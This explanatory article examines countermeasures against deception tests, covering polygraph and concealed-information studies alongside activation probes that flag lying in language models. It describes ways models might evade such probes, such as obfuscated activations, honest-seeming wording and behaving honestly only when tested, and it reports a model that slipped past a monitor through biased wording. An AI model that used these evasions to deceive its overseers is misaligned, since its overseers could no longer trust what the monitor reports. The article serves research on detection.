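# Countermeasures and evasion in deception tests of people and AI models

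## What does a deception test measure, and what is a countermeasure?

A deception test infers lying or concealed knowledge from a measured trace rather than from the facts of the case. Recording how much a suspect sweats when an examiner mentions a stolen watch is a deception test, while finding the watch in the suspect's drawer is ordinary detective work. The polygraph, the best-known instrument, records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin while a person answers yes-or-no questions. Psychologists reported raised blood pressure during lies as early as 1917, and researchers have since tried brain waves, brain scans, eye movements and the wording of statements. In the 2020s, some began studying large language models, the AI systems that produce text and increasingly carry out tasks. A model can contradict what it reports elsewhere, and researchers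 can look for a trace of this in the numbers it computes as it writes.

Deception tests appeal partly because people are so poor at detecting lies unaided. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* (2026) reports that people tell lies from truths correctly about 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Instruments can do better, but most of the evidence comes from subjects who were not trained in countermeasures, which are things a subject does deliberately to change the result of a test. The people a security agency would most like to catch have the most reason to learn them. Tests may therefore be much less accurate on subjects who know about countermeasures than on those who don't. How much less is an open question, both for the polygraph and for similar tests of AI models.

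### No trace belongs to lying alone

No known bodily response occurs only when people lie, according to *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review that a National Research Council scientific committee prepared for the US government. People who lie to an examiner often fear being caught, and fear changes heart rate and sweating. But an honest person may fear not being believed, or just fear the test, and the chart will look much the same. The council regarded this ambiguity as inherent in the measurements and expected only modest gains from better technique.

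Brain scans have the same problem. If a brain region becomes active when people lie, a researcher might treat activity there as a sign of lying, which neuroscientists call a reverse inference. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (2013) explains that this inference would be valid only if the activity occurred in lying and in nothing else, but a brain state can correspond to several mental states, and vice versa. Gestures and facial expressions are no more specific to lying, since the same changes appear in honest and deceptive people, according to *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026).

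In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) treat it as an open empirical question whether a language model has any internal feature that is active whenever it deceives. By default, they expect the simpler kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms with little in common. They compare this to interrogation, which works to the extent that liars tend to be stressed, even though people can lie without being stressed.

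A strong response therefore means little by itself, and every test has to compare it with something else. The three designs below differ mainly in what they compare it with.

### The comparison question test

The comparison question test is a polygraph format that compares a person's responses to questions about the offence and to other questions meant to provoke concern. According to Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, US law-enforcement agencies prefer this method, but most researchers think it lacks a scientific foundation.

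The test begins with an interview. The examiner reviews the questions with the examinee and decides which ones will serve for comparison. The examiner may also try to convince the examinee that the instrument will catch any lie, so the examinee's beliefs about the test are part of it from the start. The National Research Council notes that this persuasion sometimes involves a demonstration that is itself deceptive.

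The examiner then records the examinee's physical responses to relevant and comparison questions. A relevant question might be "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" A comparison question might be "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Most people have something to hide on the second question, and the examiner either expects a lie there or instructs the examinee to tell one. In theory, a guilty person will worry most about the bank question, while an innocent person, who can deny the robbery truthfully, will worry at least as much about the comparison question. The examiner compares each person's two responses with each other because people differ too much in how strongly their bodies react for an absolute level to be informative.

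An invented example shows the arithmetic. Say that an examinee's response measures 8 on the relevant question and 5 on the comparison question:

difference = relevant − comparison = 8 − 5 = +3

The relevant question drew the larger response, so the verdict is "deceptive". If the comparison response rises from 5 to 9 and nothing else changes, the difference becomes 8 − 9 = −1 and the verdict reverses, even though the response to the bank question is still 8. To get the same −1 by suppression, the examinee would have to lower the relevant response from 8 to 4. It may well be easier to become more agitated on purpose than to become calm. The National Research Council observed that most of the physical countermeasures in the literature appear to target the comparison questions. It added that many people believe suppression does not work, but that it had found no reported investigations of the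 matter.

Real scoring is more elaborate. Examiners commonly grade each comparison on each bodily channel from −3 to +3, add up the grades, and treat a middle band of totals as inconclusive. But the result still depends on the subtraction, which has a weakness unrelated to countermeasures. An innocent weapons scientist who finds a question about espionage more alarming than one about petty theft will also produce the 8 and the 5.

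### The concealed information test

The concealed information test measures whether a person responds differently to a detail that only someone with guilty knowledge would recognise. It does not try to detect lies. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask where the burglar got in and then read out five possibilities, one of which is correct: the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony, or a room on the second floor. An innocent person who has heard nothing about the case would not know which one is correct.

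The usual explanation is the orienting response, the bodily reaction to something new or personally significant, such as hearing one's own name at a noisy party. *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition* (2024) describes a second theory, in which people's efforts to hide their reaction by suppressing their arousal also contribute to the effect.

Unlike the comparison question test, this format lets the examiner calculate the chance that an innocent person will appear guilty. If a question has five equally plausible options, a person who does not know the answer has a one in five chance of responding most strongly to the true one. The chance of this happening on five such questions in a row is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. This figure holds only if the details have not leaked through the press or earlier interviews.

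The test detects recognition. In the card test, a laboratory version, a participant picks one card from a set, and that card draws a distinctive response when the participant denies knowing any of the cards. It also does so when the participant claims to know all of them, even though the lies are then about the other cards. Ben-Shakhar therefore stresses that a positive result does not show guilt or even deception, since a person may have learned the information in some other way.

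The baseline here is the response to the false options. A subject who knows the true detail can pass without reversing the difference between the responses. The true detail only has to stop standing out, which can happen if the response to it shrinks or the responses to the false options grow.

### The deception probe

A deception probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that scores a model's activations as honest or deceptive. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing text. At each layer, the activations for each word or word fragment form a long list, or vector, which researchers write as h.

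Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, set out a typical procedure. The researchers collect responses with labels, some truthful and some deceptive, and store the activations that the model produces for them at a chosen layer. They then fit a weight for each activation (the vector w) and a constant b, so that

score = w·h + b

comes out high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the products are summed. To test a new response, they average its activations, compute the score and compare it with a threshold.

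With only two activations, the score w·h + b can be calculated by hand. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = −4, and the test flags any score above 0 as deceptive. A response with h = (3, 1) scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 4 = 1 and is flagged. A response with h = (2, 1) scores −1 and passes.

This test also relies on a comparison, though a less obvious one than the polygraph's. In one of the simplest versions that Moustafa and colleagues tested, w is the average activation vector of the deceptive examples minus the average of the honest ones. The baseline is a set of other texts that the researcher chose in advance, whereas the polygraph compares a person with themselves a minute later. w will therefore pick up any difference between the deceptive and honest examples. Moustafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes confused lying with grammatical negation.

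### How countermeasures differ

Krapohl (2009), in *Taxonomy of Polygraph Countermeasures*, defines a countermeasure as "any method used with the intent of precluding a correct polygraph outcome". Taken literally, this excludes innocent people who try to make sure they pass, but the wider definition given at the start includes them. Krapohl sorts countermeasures by mechanism into four classes: physical, such as muscle tension and self-inflicted pain; mental, such as emotional imagery and counting; pharmacological, which rely on drugs; and behavioural, which consist of how the subject acts towards the examiner and the procedure.

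These classes suit tests that record a person's bodily responses, but they do not carry over well to written statements or language models. For those, it is more useful to ask which part of the test has changed.

| What changes | In a test of a person | In a test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | The response to the relevant question or the true detail gets weaker | Activations no longer trigger the probe although the deception continues ("obfuscated activations") |
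| The baseline | Responses to the comparison questions or false details get stronger | Honest responses also score high, so that a threshold which spares them spares the deceptive ones too |
| The wording | The liar rewrites the statement so that it reads like a true one | The deceptive text takes on the features of honest text |
| The conduct | The subject does not offend or lie while under test | The model behaves honestly in tests and differently elsewhere |

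The last row differs from the others because the subject does nothing wrong during the test, so there is no deception to detect. A verdict of "honest" is correct for that period, but it doesn't show how the subject behaves at other times.

### Measuring accuracy

In a hypothetical example, a test gives five deceptive answers scores of 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and five honest answers scores of 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The test flags every score above 4.5.

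The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that the test flags, which here is four out of five, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags, which here is one out of five, or 20 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of deceptive and honest cases that the test classifies correctly, which here is (80 + 80) / 2 = 80 per cent.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random deceptive case scores above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has 25 such pairs, and the deceptive answer scores higher in 22 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

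Now raise the threshold to 6.5. The true positive rate falls to 60 per cent and the false positive rate to zero. Balanced accuracy is still 80 per cent and AUROC is still 0.88, yet the test now misses twice as many lies and accuses nobody falsely. Which threshold is better depends on what each kind of error costs, and the National Research Council rightly calls it a policy choice. (How likely a flagged subject is to be lying depends also on how many of those tested are liars.)

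A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive cases when the threshold is set to allow few false positives. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive cases at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The deceptive transcripts came from Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed them to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used that model's activations. The probe therefore relied on information available to a reader of the text, which was not necessarily a trace of Gemini's own processing.

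The true positive rate can also mislead on its own. One of the probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested flagged 76 per cent of a set of deceptive multiple-choice answers, but its AUROC on the same set was 0.31, worse than guessing. Every flagged lie scores higher than every unflagged honest answer, so 0.76 × (1 − false positive rate) cannot exceed the AUROC of 0.31. The probe must therefore have flagged at least 59 per cent of the honest answers.

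Small choices in setting the threshold matter too. *Did you lie?* describes an attempt to reproduce a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025.

The replication in *Did you lie?* (2026) matched the published performance only by following the original paper's code where it appeared to differ from the paper itself. The code took the top 1 per cent of scores for individual word fragments, pooled over all the honest samples, whereas the paper's description implied the top 1 per cent of scores for whole responses.

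### Three questions about validity

People who ask whether a deception test "works" may be asking any of three questions. Does it distinguish deceptive subjects from honest ones when they are unaware or untrained? Does it measure deception itself? Does it still distinguish the two groups once subjects adapt?

The National Research Council concluded that, for examinees untrained in countermeasures, polygraph tests about specific incidents perform well above chance but well below perfection.

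The second question concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure rather than something that accompanies it. *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly. Participants lay in a brain scanner and advised another player which of two payouts to choose, one better for the adviser and one better for the other player. In the main task, the advice was a factual claim about which option would earn the other player more, so selfish advice was a lie. In the control task, the adviser only stated a preference, so selfish advice was not a lie. A predictor trained on the main task distinguished brain images of lying from those of honesty 78.8 per cent of the time. On the control task, it distinguished selfish from unselfish choices 69.7 per cent of the time, and the difference between the two rates was not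 statistically significant. Much of what looked like lie detection was detection of self-interest. When the researchers retrained the predictor so that it had to fail on the control task, it kept some ability to predict deception.

Good answers to the first two questions do not settle the third. The National Research Council gives the example of airport X-ray machines, which might look very accurate simply because nobody in the trials tried to disguise anything. A sound theory of why a test works helps identify which forms of interference to worry about, but it does not guarantee that the test will withstand them. Ben-Shakhar considers the concealed information test the only psychophysiological method with a proper scientific grounding, but still lists countermeasures among its weaknesses.

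Awareness of being tested may also matter before the subject tries any countermeasure. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* (2013) reports an experiment in which participants committed a mock theft and then answered questions in a scanner, believing at some times that a lie detector was on and at others that it was off. Lying raised activity in the left temporal pole and around the right hippocampus only when they believed it was on. The experiment compared regional brain activity, not verdicts, so it does not show that awareness would make a test less accurate. It does suggest that the trace of a lie can vary with what the subject believes, even if the subject does not try to alter it.

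### Where the comparison between people and models is loose

A detector-aware subject is a person or model that can adapt to a deception test and either has information about the test or has been shaped by its verdicts. A person who uses a countermeasure knows about the test and deliberately tries to pass it. A model may instead learn to pass because training rewarded whatever passed, which doesn't require the model to represent the test.

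Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, with no decision involved. An opossum that plays dead is responding to circumstances, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. It is often hard to place a model on this scale. In one of their examples, other researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a trained reflex than a plan to conceal something, because the task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could tell. Investigators would have to vary what the model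 has reason to believe about its reader and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Tests of people and models also differ in how well the researcher knows the ground truth. In a mock-crime experiment, the researcher knows who took the money and can be fairly sure that the thief knows it too. With a model, the researcher has to infer what it "believes" from its answers in other contexts, and the context can change the belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They concluded that its claim to be Qwen was better described as an honest mistake than as a lie.

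The word "countermeasure" fits a model's behavior only if there is evidence that the model behaves that way because of the test. If training has simply shifted the model's activations, "adaptation" is the safer term. A probe that misses the deception has failed in either case, but the remedy may differ, because changing the training procedure might remove an adaptation without removing an intention to evade the test.

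## What do trained countermeasures do to the polygraph?

The National Research Council analysed 52 sets of laboratory data on the polygraph, covering 3,099 examinations of people untrained in countermeasures, and found a median AUROC of 0.86. Seven sets of field data had a median of 0.89. The council thought that such figures probably overstate accuracy even in ordinary criminal investigations.

To measure what training does, researchers need guilty people who know how the test works and have learned a way to defeat it. Because few such people volunteer, researchers stage a crime. They tell some participants to steal something, train some of the thieves, and send everyone to an examiner who does not know which group each person is in. The effect of training is the difference in results between trained and untrained thieves.

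### Two experiments with students

Charles Honts and Robert Hodes ran two early experiments of this kind on the comparison question test at Virginia Polytechnic Institute in 1981 and 1982. They described both in *Polygraph*, the American Polygraph Association's journal (Honts and Hodes, 1983). These appear to be the experiments they published with David Raskin in 1985, in a paper that later reviews cite.

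The 1981 experiment, which Honts also submitted as a master's thesis, *The effects of simple physical countermeasures on the physiological detection of deception* (1982), had 48 students in four groups of 12. One group was innocent, and the other three stole an examination paper from a desk. Of those three, one had no training, one learned to bite the tongue, and one learned to press the toes against the floor. Each student would earn double course credit if the examiner reported them as truthful.

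Training made no statistically significant difference to the examiner's scores or verdicts. It did significantly affect one bodily measure, the size of the pulse in the finger, when the researchers quantified the recordings objectively. But the groups were small and 42 per cent of all verdicts were inconclusive, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect on the outcome.

The 1982 experiment had 57 students in three groups of 19: innocent people, untrained thieves and trained thieves. The trained thieves had more preparation than those in the 1981 experiment and used both tactics together. This time, five of the trained thieves passed as truthful, while none of the untrained ones did. The examiner also watched each person and glanced at the charts to judge whether that person had used a countermeasure.

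| Verdict on the trained thieves | Number of people | Number the examiner suspected of a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 5 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 7 | 3 |
| Deceptive | 7 | 6 |

Honts and Hodes give the pass rate as 42 per cent, which is five out of the 12 people who received a definite verdict. Out of all 19 people tested, it is 26 per cent. If an inconclusive result also counts as a success, as it might for a suspect whom the police have no other reason to hold, the rate is 12 out of 19, or 63 per cent. The sample is also very small, so a 95 per cent confidence interval around five out of 12 runs from roughly 19 to 68 per cent.

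The researchers changed both the number of tactics and the test itself between the experiments. They added a blood-pressure cuff, asked three pairs of relevant and comparison questions instead of two, and recorded three charts instead of four. It is unclear whether the results differed because people used two tactics instead of one, because the test changed, or because the 1981 experiment was too small.

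### The 1994 experiment

The best-known result comes from *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (Honts, Raskin and Kircher, 1994). The researchers recruited 120 people from the general community instead of a psychology class, and their examiner used field techniques. Twenty participants were innocent and 100 were guilty. The researchers trained 80 of the guilty participants in either a physical countermeasure (biting the tongue or pressing the toes to the floor) or a mental one (counting backward by seven), and left the other 20 untrained for comparison.

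About half of the trained participants beat the test, and the mental and physical countermeasures were equally effective. The countermeasures affected the cardiovascular measures most. That fits the 1981 experiment, where only the finger pulse changed reliably.

A sample of 80 trained people gives a much more precise estimate than one of 12 or 19. If all 80 had received a definite verdict, the confidence interval around one half would run from about 39 to 61 per cent, and inconclusive results would widen it. The finding also doesn't depend on one kind of tactic, so it is harder to attribute to a quirk of the procedure.

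Suppose a polygraph test flags 85 of every 100 untrained liars and 15 of every 100 honest people, so its balanced accuracy is 85 per cent. If it flags only 50 of every 100 liars trained in countermeasures, balanced accuracy falls to (50 + 85) / 2 = 67.5 per cent. The entire drop comes from missed liars, because training them doesn't change honest people's results.

An agency might not notice the effect of countermeasures if few liars are trained. If the test catches 85 per cent of untrained liars and 50 per cent of trained ones, and one liar in 20 has had training, it still catches 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 50 ≈ 83 per cent overall. Field studies probably wouldn't reveal the effect either, because they usually establish guilt from confessions or apparently definitive evidence, and a guilty person who passes is less likely to face the questioning that leads to a confession. Successful countermeasures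 therefore tend to be missing from the data, so a good average in the field is weak evidence that the test catches trained liars.

### Why mental and physical tactics can work equally well

Biting one's tongue and doing arithmetic seem very different, and it would be surprising if they had exactly the same effect on the body. But they don't need to. Kuczek and Nelson (2022), in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment*, describe how examiners turn skin responses into points under one current method, the Empirical Scoring System. Write C for the response to a comparison question and R for the response to a relevant one. Then

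Diff = C − R

which is the earlier subtraction turned round, so that a positive result now points towards truthfulness. If Diff is clearly positive, the examiner records +2. If it is clearly negative, the examiner records −2, and if it is close to zero, 0.

A guilty person with R = 8 and C = 5 has a Diff of −3 and a score of −2. If one tactic raised C to 11 and another raised it to 15, Diff would become +3 or +7, but both would score +2 because the scoring keeps the direction of the difference and discards most of its size. Two tactics can therefore produce the same pass rate as long as both are strong enough to change the direction. The points also can't be used to tell whether a response came from pain, mental effort or worry about the question.

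The same arithmetic may explain why drugs have done poorly. A sedative that halved every response would turn 8 and 5 into 4 and 2.5, and the difference would still be negative. Stronger sedation might make the result inconclusive, but it could not make a deceptive pattern look truthful unless it acted on some questions and not others. Honts and Hodes made this argument in 1983, when they knew of no published study of drugs and the comparison question test. The National Research Council found a little evidence from concealed information tests. One experiment reported that the tranquilliser meprobamate impaired detection, but a later one at the same dose found no effect, and neither diazepam nor the stimulant methylphenidate made a difference.

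This account of the scoring explains how mental and physical tactics could be equally effective, but it does not show that they generally are. The council read the whole series of experiments by Honts and his colleagues as suggesting that physical tactics work better than mental ones, and that a combination probably works best. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* also reports a smaller effect for the mental tactic in the concealed information version of the experiment. Other researchers' results were mixed. Kubis in 1962 and Wakamatsu in 1987 found that some mental countermeasures reduced accuracy, while Ben-Shakhar and his co-authors twice found relatively weak effects, and Timm found that posthypnotic suggestion did not work.

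Sources also differ on which bodily response countermeasures affect most. According to the council, mental countermeasures work particularly through the skin response, but the 1994 experiment found the strongest effects in the cardiovascular measures. If the most affected response varies with the tactic or the laboratory, an examiner can't protect the test by giving less weight to one measure.

### Can examiners recognise a countermeasure?

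A countermeasure that the examiner notices may do the examinee more harm than good. Several agencies told the National Research Council that they may treat people judged to be using countermeasures as if they had failed the test. An examinee's result can therefore depend on whether the examiner judges correctly.

Polygraph examiners have traditionally been confident that they can spot attempts to distort a test. Honts and Hodes quote training materials and textbooks from the 1970s describing such attempts as obvious to an experienced examiner. One examiner, Magiera, reviewed 100 deceptive cases from his own files and reported that 90 per cent of the subjects in specific-issue examinations had attempted some kind of deliberate distortion. But files like these contain only the distortions that an examiner saw, or thought he saw, so they can't show how many he missed.

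Researchers in the mock-crime experiments know whom they trained, so they can check whether examiners detect countermeasures. In the 1981 experiment, the examiner identified nine of the 24 trained thieves while watching them, but he also suspected four of the 12 innocent people, none of whom reported trying countermeasures. A second examiner, who saw only the charts, identified six of the 24. The two examiners hardly agreed on whom to suspect, with a kappa of 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

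In 1982, the examiner was right 63 per cent of the time when he judged from observation whether a student was using countermeasures. Only a third of the students were trained, so if none of the others used a countermeasure, an examiner who never suspected anyone would have been right 67 per cent of the time. After a longer study of the charts, the examiner was right 72 per cent of the time, which Honts and Hodes still did not consider better than chance.

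The examiner suspected countermeasures in six of the seven trained thieves who failed the test but in only one of the five who passed, so his suspicions were little help in catching the people he most needed to catch. Clumsy countermeasures may be both easy to see and ineffective, or an examiner who already thinks someone looks guilty may be more likely to suspect them of cheating.

In both experiments, the examiner knew which tactics to expect and how many people would use them, an advantage that no examiner has in the field.

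Later studies with more examiners found much the same. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, gave the charts of 192 people to three instructors from the US Department of Defense's polygraph school. None of the 192 had received training, though many had tried countermeasures of their own. The instructors rated how likely each person was to have used a countermeasure, and the average correlation between their ratings and what people reported doing was −0.01. Converted into yes-or-no decisions, the ratings produced 44 findings of countermeasure use, 21 of them for innocent people. Half of the participants were innocent, so choosing at random would have done about as well.

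Goodson, Honts and colleagues (2014) studied real examinations in *Pre-test Breathing Instructions Increase Perceptions of Respiratory Countermeasures*. Thirteen experienced examiners from the Texas Department of Public Safety each reviewed the charts of 60 police applicants and said whether the breathing looked like an attempt to alter the result. Their agreement was 0.34, on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.8 for important decisions. The study could not measure how often the examiners were right, because nobody knew which applicants had used countermeasures, but with so much disagreement some of their judgments must have been wrong.

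The study also found that telling applicants beforehand to breathe normally and avoid deep breaths, a common precaution, backfired. Half of the applicants had examiners who gave this instruction. Reviewers suspected countermeasures in 34 per cent of their judgements of these applicants, against 23 per cent for the rest. Monge (2026), in *Respiratory Hyperawareness in Polygraph Evaluations*, suggests a possible reason, which is that people who become too aware of their breathing disrupt its automatic control and make it irregular. An honest applicant who tries to follow the instruction may therefore appear to be using countermeasures. The effect was modest, though, and came from examinations by only three examiners.

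Breathing is a particularly poor guide to whether someone is using countermeasures. Goodson and colleagues report that Honts and Crawford found in 2010 that truthful people commonly produce, without prompting, breathing patterns that appear identical to those taught in countermeasure manuals. Many of the patterns in the manuals come from the training materials of polygraph schools, so examiners and people trying to beat the test have been learning partly from the same list. No scientific study had shown that those patterns indicate a countermeasure.

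### Sensors and statistical rules

Instruments may detect countermeasures better than observers do, at least when the tactics involve movement. Honts, Raskin and Kircher reported in 1987 that recordings of muscle activity could detect physical countermeasures. The National Research Council also cites a 1990 study by Raskin and Kircher in which movement detectors picked up some specific types of countermeasure, but it called the general validity of such devices a matter for conjecture. In the 1994 experiment, the countermeasures were difficult to detect with instruments or by observation.

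The American Polygraph Association has required examiners to use activity sensors since 2012. Yet Goodson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there were no validated rules for interpreting the sensors' recordings, and no studies of their accuracy with people known to be innocent, guilty or using countermeasures. A sensor may well show that somebody moved, but the examiner still has to decide whether the movement was a countermeasure or ordinary fidgeting, and examiners have done very badly at this kind of judgement.

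A statistical rule could at least make the decision consistent. In OSS-3, a computer scoring method, the examiner marks the disturbed parts of the recording. The software then calculates the probability that the disturbances would fall where they did by chance, and alerts the examiner if that probability is low. This is sensible because a tactic has to be applied systematically to change the result, while fidgeting should be scattered across the test. But as of 2014 no scientific study had tested whether the method works, and the examiner still has to recognise what counts as a disturbance.

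Mental countermeasures are even harder to detect, because there may be no movement to record. The council found no evidence that examiners can detect them, and Goodson and colleagues called the matter an open question. The council suggested looking for patterns of physiological response, perhaps in measures that the polygraph does not take, that distinguish pain or mental effort from the response to a lie. It thought such patterns very likely exist but found no attempts to identify them.

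### The profession's reply

Kuczek and Nelson accept that undetected countermeasures could let more guilty people pass, but they argue that succeeding is harder than it sounds. An innocent person who uses a countermeasure only has to strengthen an existing pattern, whereas a guilty person has to reverse one and still produce recordings that look like the body's normal, involuntary activity. They call it "an ambitious suggestion" that voluntary effort could easily accomplish this.

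They add that the guilty person faces a dilemma. Altering responses at random is unlikely to change the total, because the test is systematic. Altering them systematically is more likely to change it, but leaves a regular pattern that an examiner might notice.

This is a good reason to think that some attempts will fail, as about half of the trained participants did in 1994, but a weaker reason to think that success must be rare. The other half reversed the pattern, and examiners who have looked for irregularities in experiments have mostly not found them. Kuczek and Nelson report no new experiment, and they say they have not addressed whether reliable countermeasures exist or how examiners might detect them. Their dilemma would be more convincing if examiners had a proven way to recognise the systematic pattern.

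But they also warn that examiners who judge countermeasures too hastily may produce more false accusations and more inconclusive results. The experiments support this. In 1982, the examiner suspected about a quarter of the innocent students of using countermeasures. Treating suspicion as a failed test would have stopped one more trained thief from passing, but it would also have failed about five of the 19 innocent people.

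### The National Research Council's judgement

In 2003, the National Research Council concluded that some studies support the hypothesis that a deceptive person can learn certain countermeasures fairly easily and use them to appear truthful without the examiner noticing. The Council knew of no scientific studies of how well countermeasures work when examiners systematically try to detect and deter them.

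Its main criticism was that most studies compared only the verdicts. A countermeasure is supposed to change the verdict by changing a bodily response. When a tactic failed, nobody could tell whether it had left the response unchanged or had changed it in a way that the scoring ignored.

The council also noted that Honts and his colleagues had produced most of the research showing substantial effects, and it wanted confirmation from other laboratories. This is a fair concern, because one group's training methods, examiners or scoring might produce effects that others would not obtain. Bias against the polygraph seems an unlikely explanation. Honts is a polygraph examiner who has argued for the test's validity for decades, and Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) concluded in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* that the test can be accurate.

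The council was most troubled that it found no research on people who were both highly motivated and extensively trained in countermeasures, although it thought foreign intelligence services could reasonably be expected to develop such training. Classified studies might exist, but nobody had told the committee of any, even in a classified briefing for some of its members.

### Which way might the laboratory figures be wrong?

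Small samples make the estimate imprecise but don't by themselves bias it. They can inflate it if researchers publish only their successes, but Honts and Hodes reported their unsuccessful 1981 experiment. The 1994 result is too large to dismiss easily as chance if few or no untrained thieves would have passed, as in 1982.

Low stakes could bias the figures either way. The students risked some course credit, while a real suspect might risk prison. If fear strengthens the response to the relevant question, as the theory of the test implies, a countermeasure must produce a larger response to exceed it. In the earlier example, raising C to 11 is enough when R is 8 but not when R is 12. The experiments would then overstate how well countermeasures work. But somebody facing prison also has a much better reason to practise, which could make countermeasures work better than in the experiments. The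 council concluded that the effects in real examinations might be larger or smaller than in experiments, and no available data show which.

Because the participants were coached by experts, the estimate is too high for most criminal suspects and possibly too low for spies. Honts, Amato and Gordon explain that the earlier experiments used expert training to imitate hostile intelligence officers preparing an agent. Rovner told people about the test and possible countermeasures without coaching them, and this did not have the same effect. Honts and his co-authors therefore think the evidence favours continued use of the polygraph, and they advise its users to consider how likely a person is to have had expert training. This is reasonable for a burglary suspect, but when an agency screens its staff for foreign agents, the test is least trustworthy for the people it is meant to find. The training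 in these experiments was very short, so a professional service could presumably do better, though no public research has shown how much better.

Examiners in the experiments may have been easier to beat than those in the field. The council points out that most studies used experimenters or research assistants, whereas a professional can interrogate the examinee, obtain admissions and repeat a doubtful test, which would make the laboratory pass rates too high for the field. But the examiner in 1981 and 1982 was experienced, had been told what to look for, and still missed about half or more of the trained thieves. Warnings may not deter people either, since according to Goodson and colleagues, telling participants about countermeasures before the test had no effect in the 1994 experiment. Vigilance might lower the pass rate in the field, but the experiments give little reason to expect the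 methods examiners have used so far to lower it by much.

Defenders of the polygraph cannot consistently dismiss the countermeasure experiments just because they took place in a laboratory. Honts, Thurber and Handler argue that laboratory results on the test's accuracy generalise to the field. The countermeasure experiments used the same sort of mock crime and participants as the accuracy studies, and often the same researchers ran them. Anyone who accepts an accuracy of 0.86 on this kind of evidence therefore has a similar reason to take seriously the finding that about half of trained liars passed.

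## Do memory and brain tests resist countermeasures better?

A concealed information test looks harder to beat than a comparison question test, because people can't decide not to recognise their own surname or a ring they stole an hour ago. But subjects can still hide the recognition by making the false details matter more to them.

### Skin responses and breathing

Two mock-crime experiments published in 1996 tested countermeasures against concealed knowledge tests that measure bodily responses. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* describes one with 40 participants, standard field equipment and a cash reward for producing a truthful result. Some of the people who knew the details of the mock crime learned to press their toes to the floor or count backward by sevens. Both tactics reduced accuracy, and the experimenters concluded that the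 test has "no special immunity" to countermeasures. However, in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019), participants used countermeasures on two of the false details, which weakened detection by the skin response but not by breathing.

Ben-Shakhar and Dolev (1996), in *Psychophysiological detection through the guilty knowledge technique*, found the same split with a different tactic. Guilty participants recalled emotional scenes from their past while the examiner presented the false details. Detection by the skin response fell significantly, whether or not the participants had practised. The researchers found no effect of the countermeasure on breathing line length, which is the length of the line that a breathing trace draws over a fixed period and gets shorter as breathing becomes shallower or slower.

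The two responses may differ because the skin response mainly reflects orienting to significant details, while breathing and heart rate reflect the effort to suppress arousal. Recalling an emotional memory can make a false detail significant, but it presumably gives the subject no reason to hide a reaction to that detail, so breathing would still differ for the true one.

*The Effects of Mental Countermeasures on Psychophysiological Memory Detection* (2023) reports a direct, preregistered test of this idea. A classical countermeasure, aimed at orienting, weakened the skin response. A new one, aimed at the effort to inhibit arousal, changed neither breathing nor heart rate. The researchers suggest that guilty people might be unable to block the instinct to hold their arousal down, but other tactics might still succeed. The result also doesn't cover deliberate changes in breathing, which anyone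 can make and which polygraph examiners have been poor at recognising.

Other studies gave mixed results. According to Elaad and Zvi, Lykken found no effect of countermeasures on the skin response in 1960, and a 2009 experiment found that physical tactics weakened it but mental ones did not. A 2016 experiment by Peth and colleagues found the skin response more vulnerable than breathing or heart rate, and eye measures such as blinking even more vulnerable. In all the studies Elaad and Zvi compare, guilty people who used countermeasures still responded more strongly to the true details than uninformed innocent people did, so the test kept some value.

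### When do several channels help?

Recording several responses protects a test only if one action does not shift them all. Matsuda, Nittono and Allen (2012), in *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, describe a common way of combining them. The examiner puts each response on a standard scale, which shows how far the response to the true detail lies above that person's own average, and then averages across the channels. In this invented example, the test reports recognition when the average exceeds 0.5:

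| | Skin | Breathing | Heart rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Skin difference disappears | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Skin difference reverses | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| All three differences disappear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

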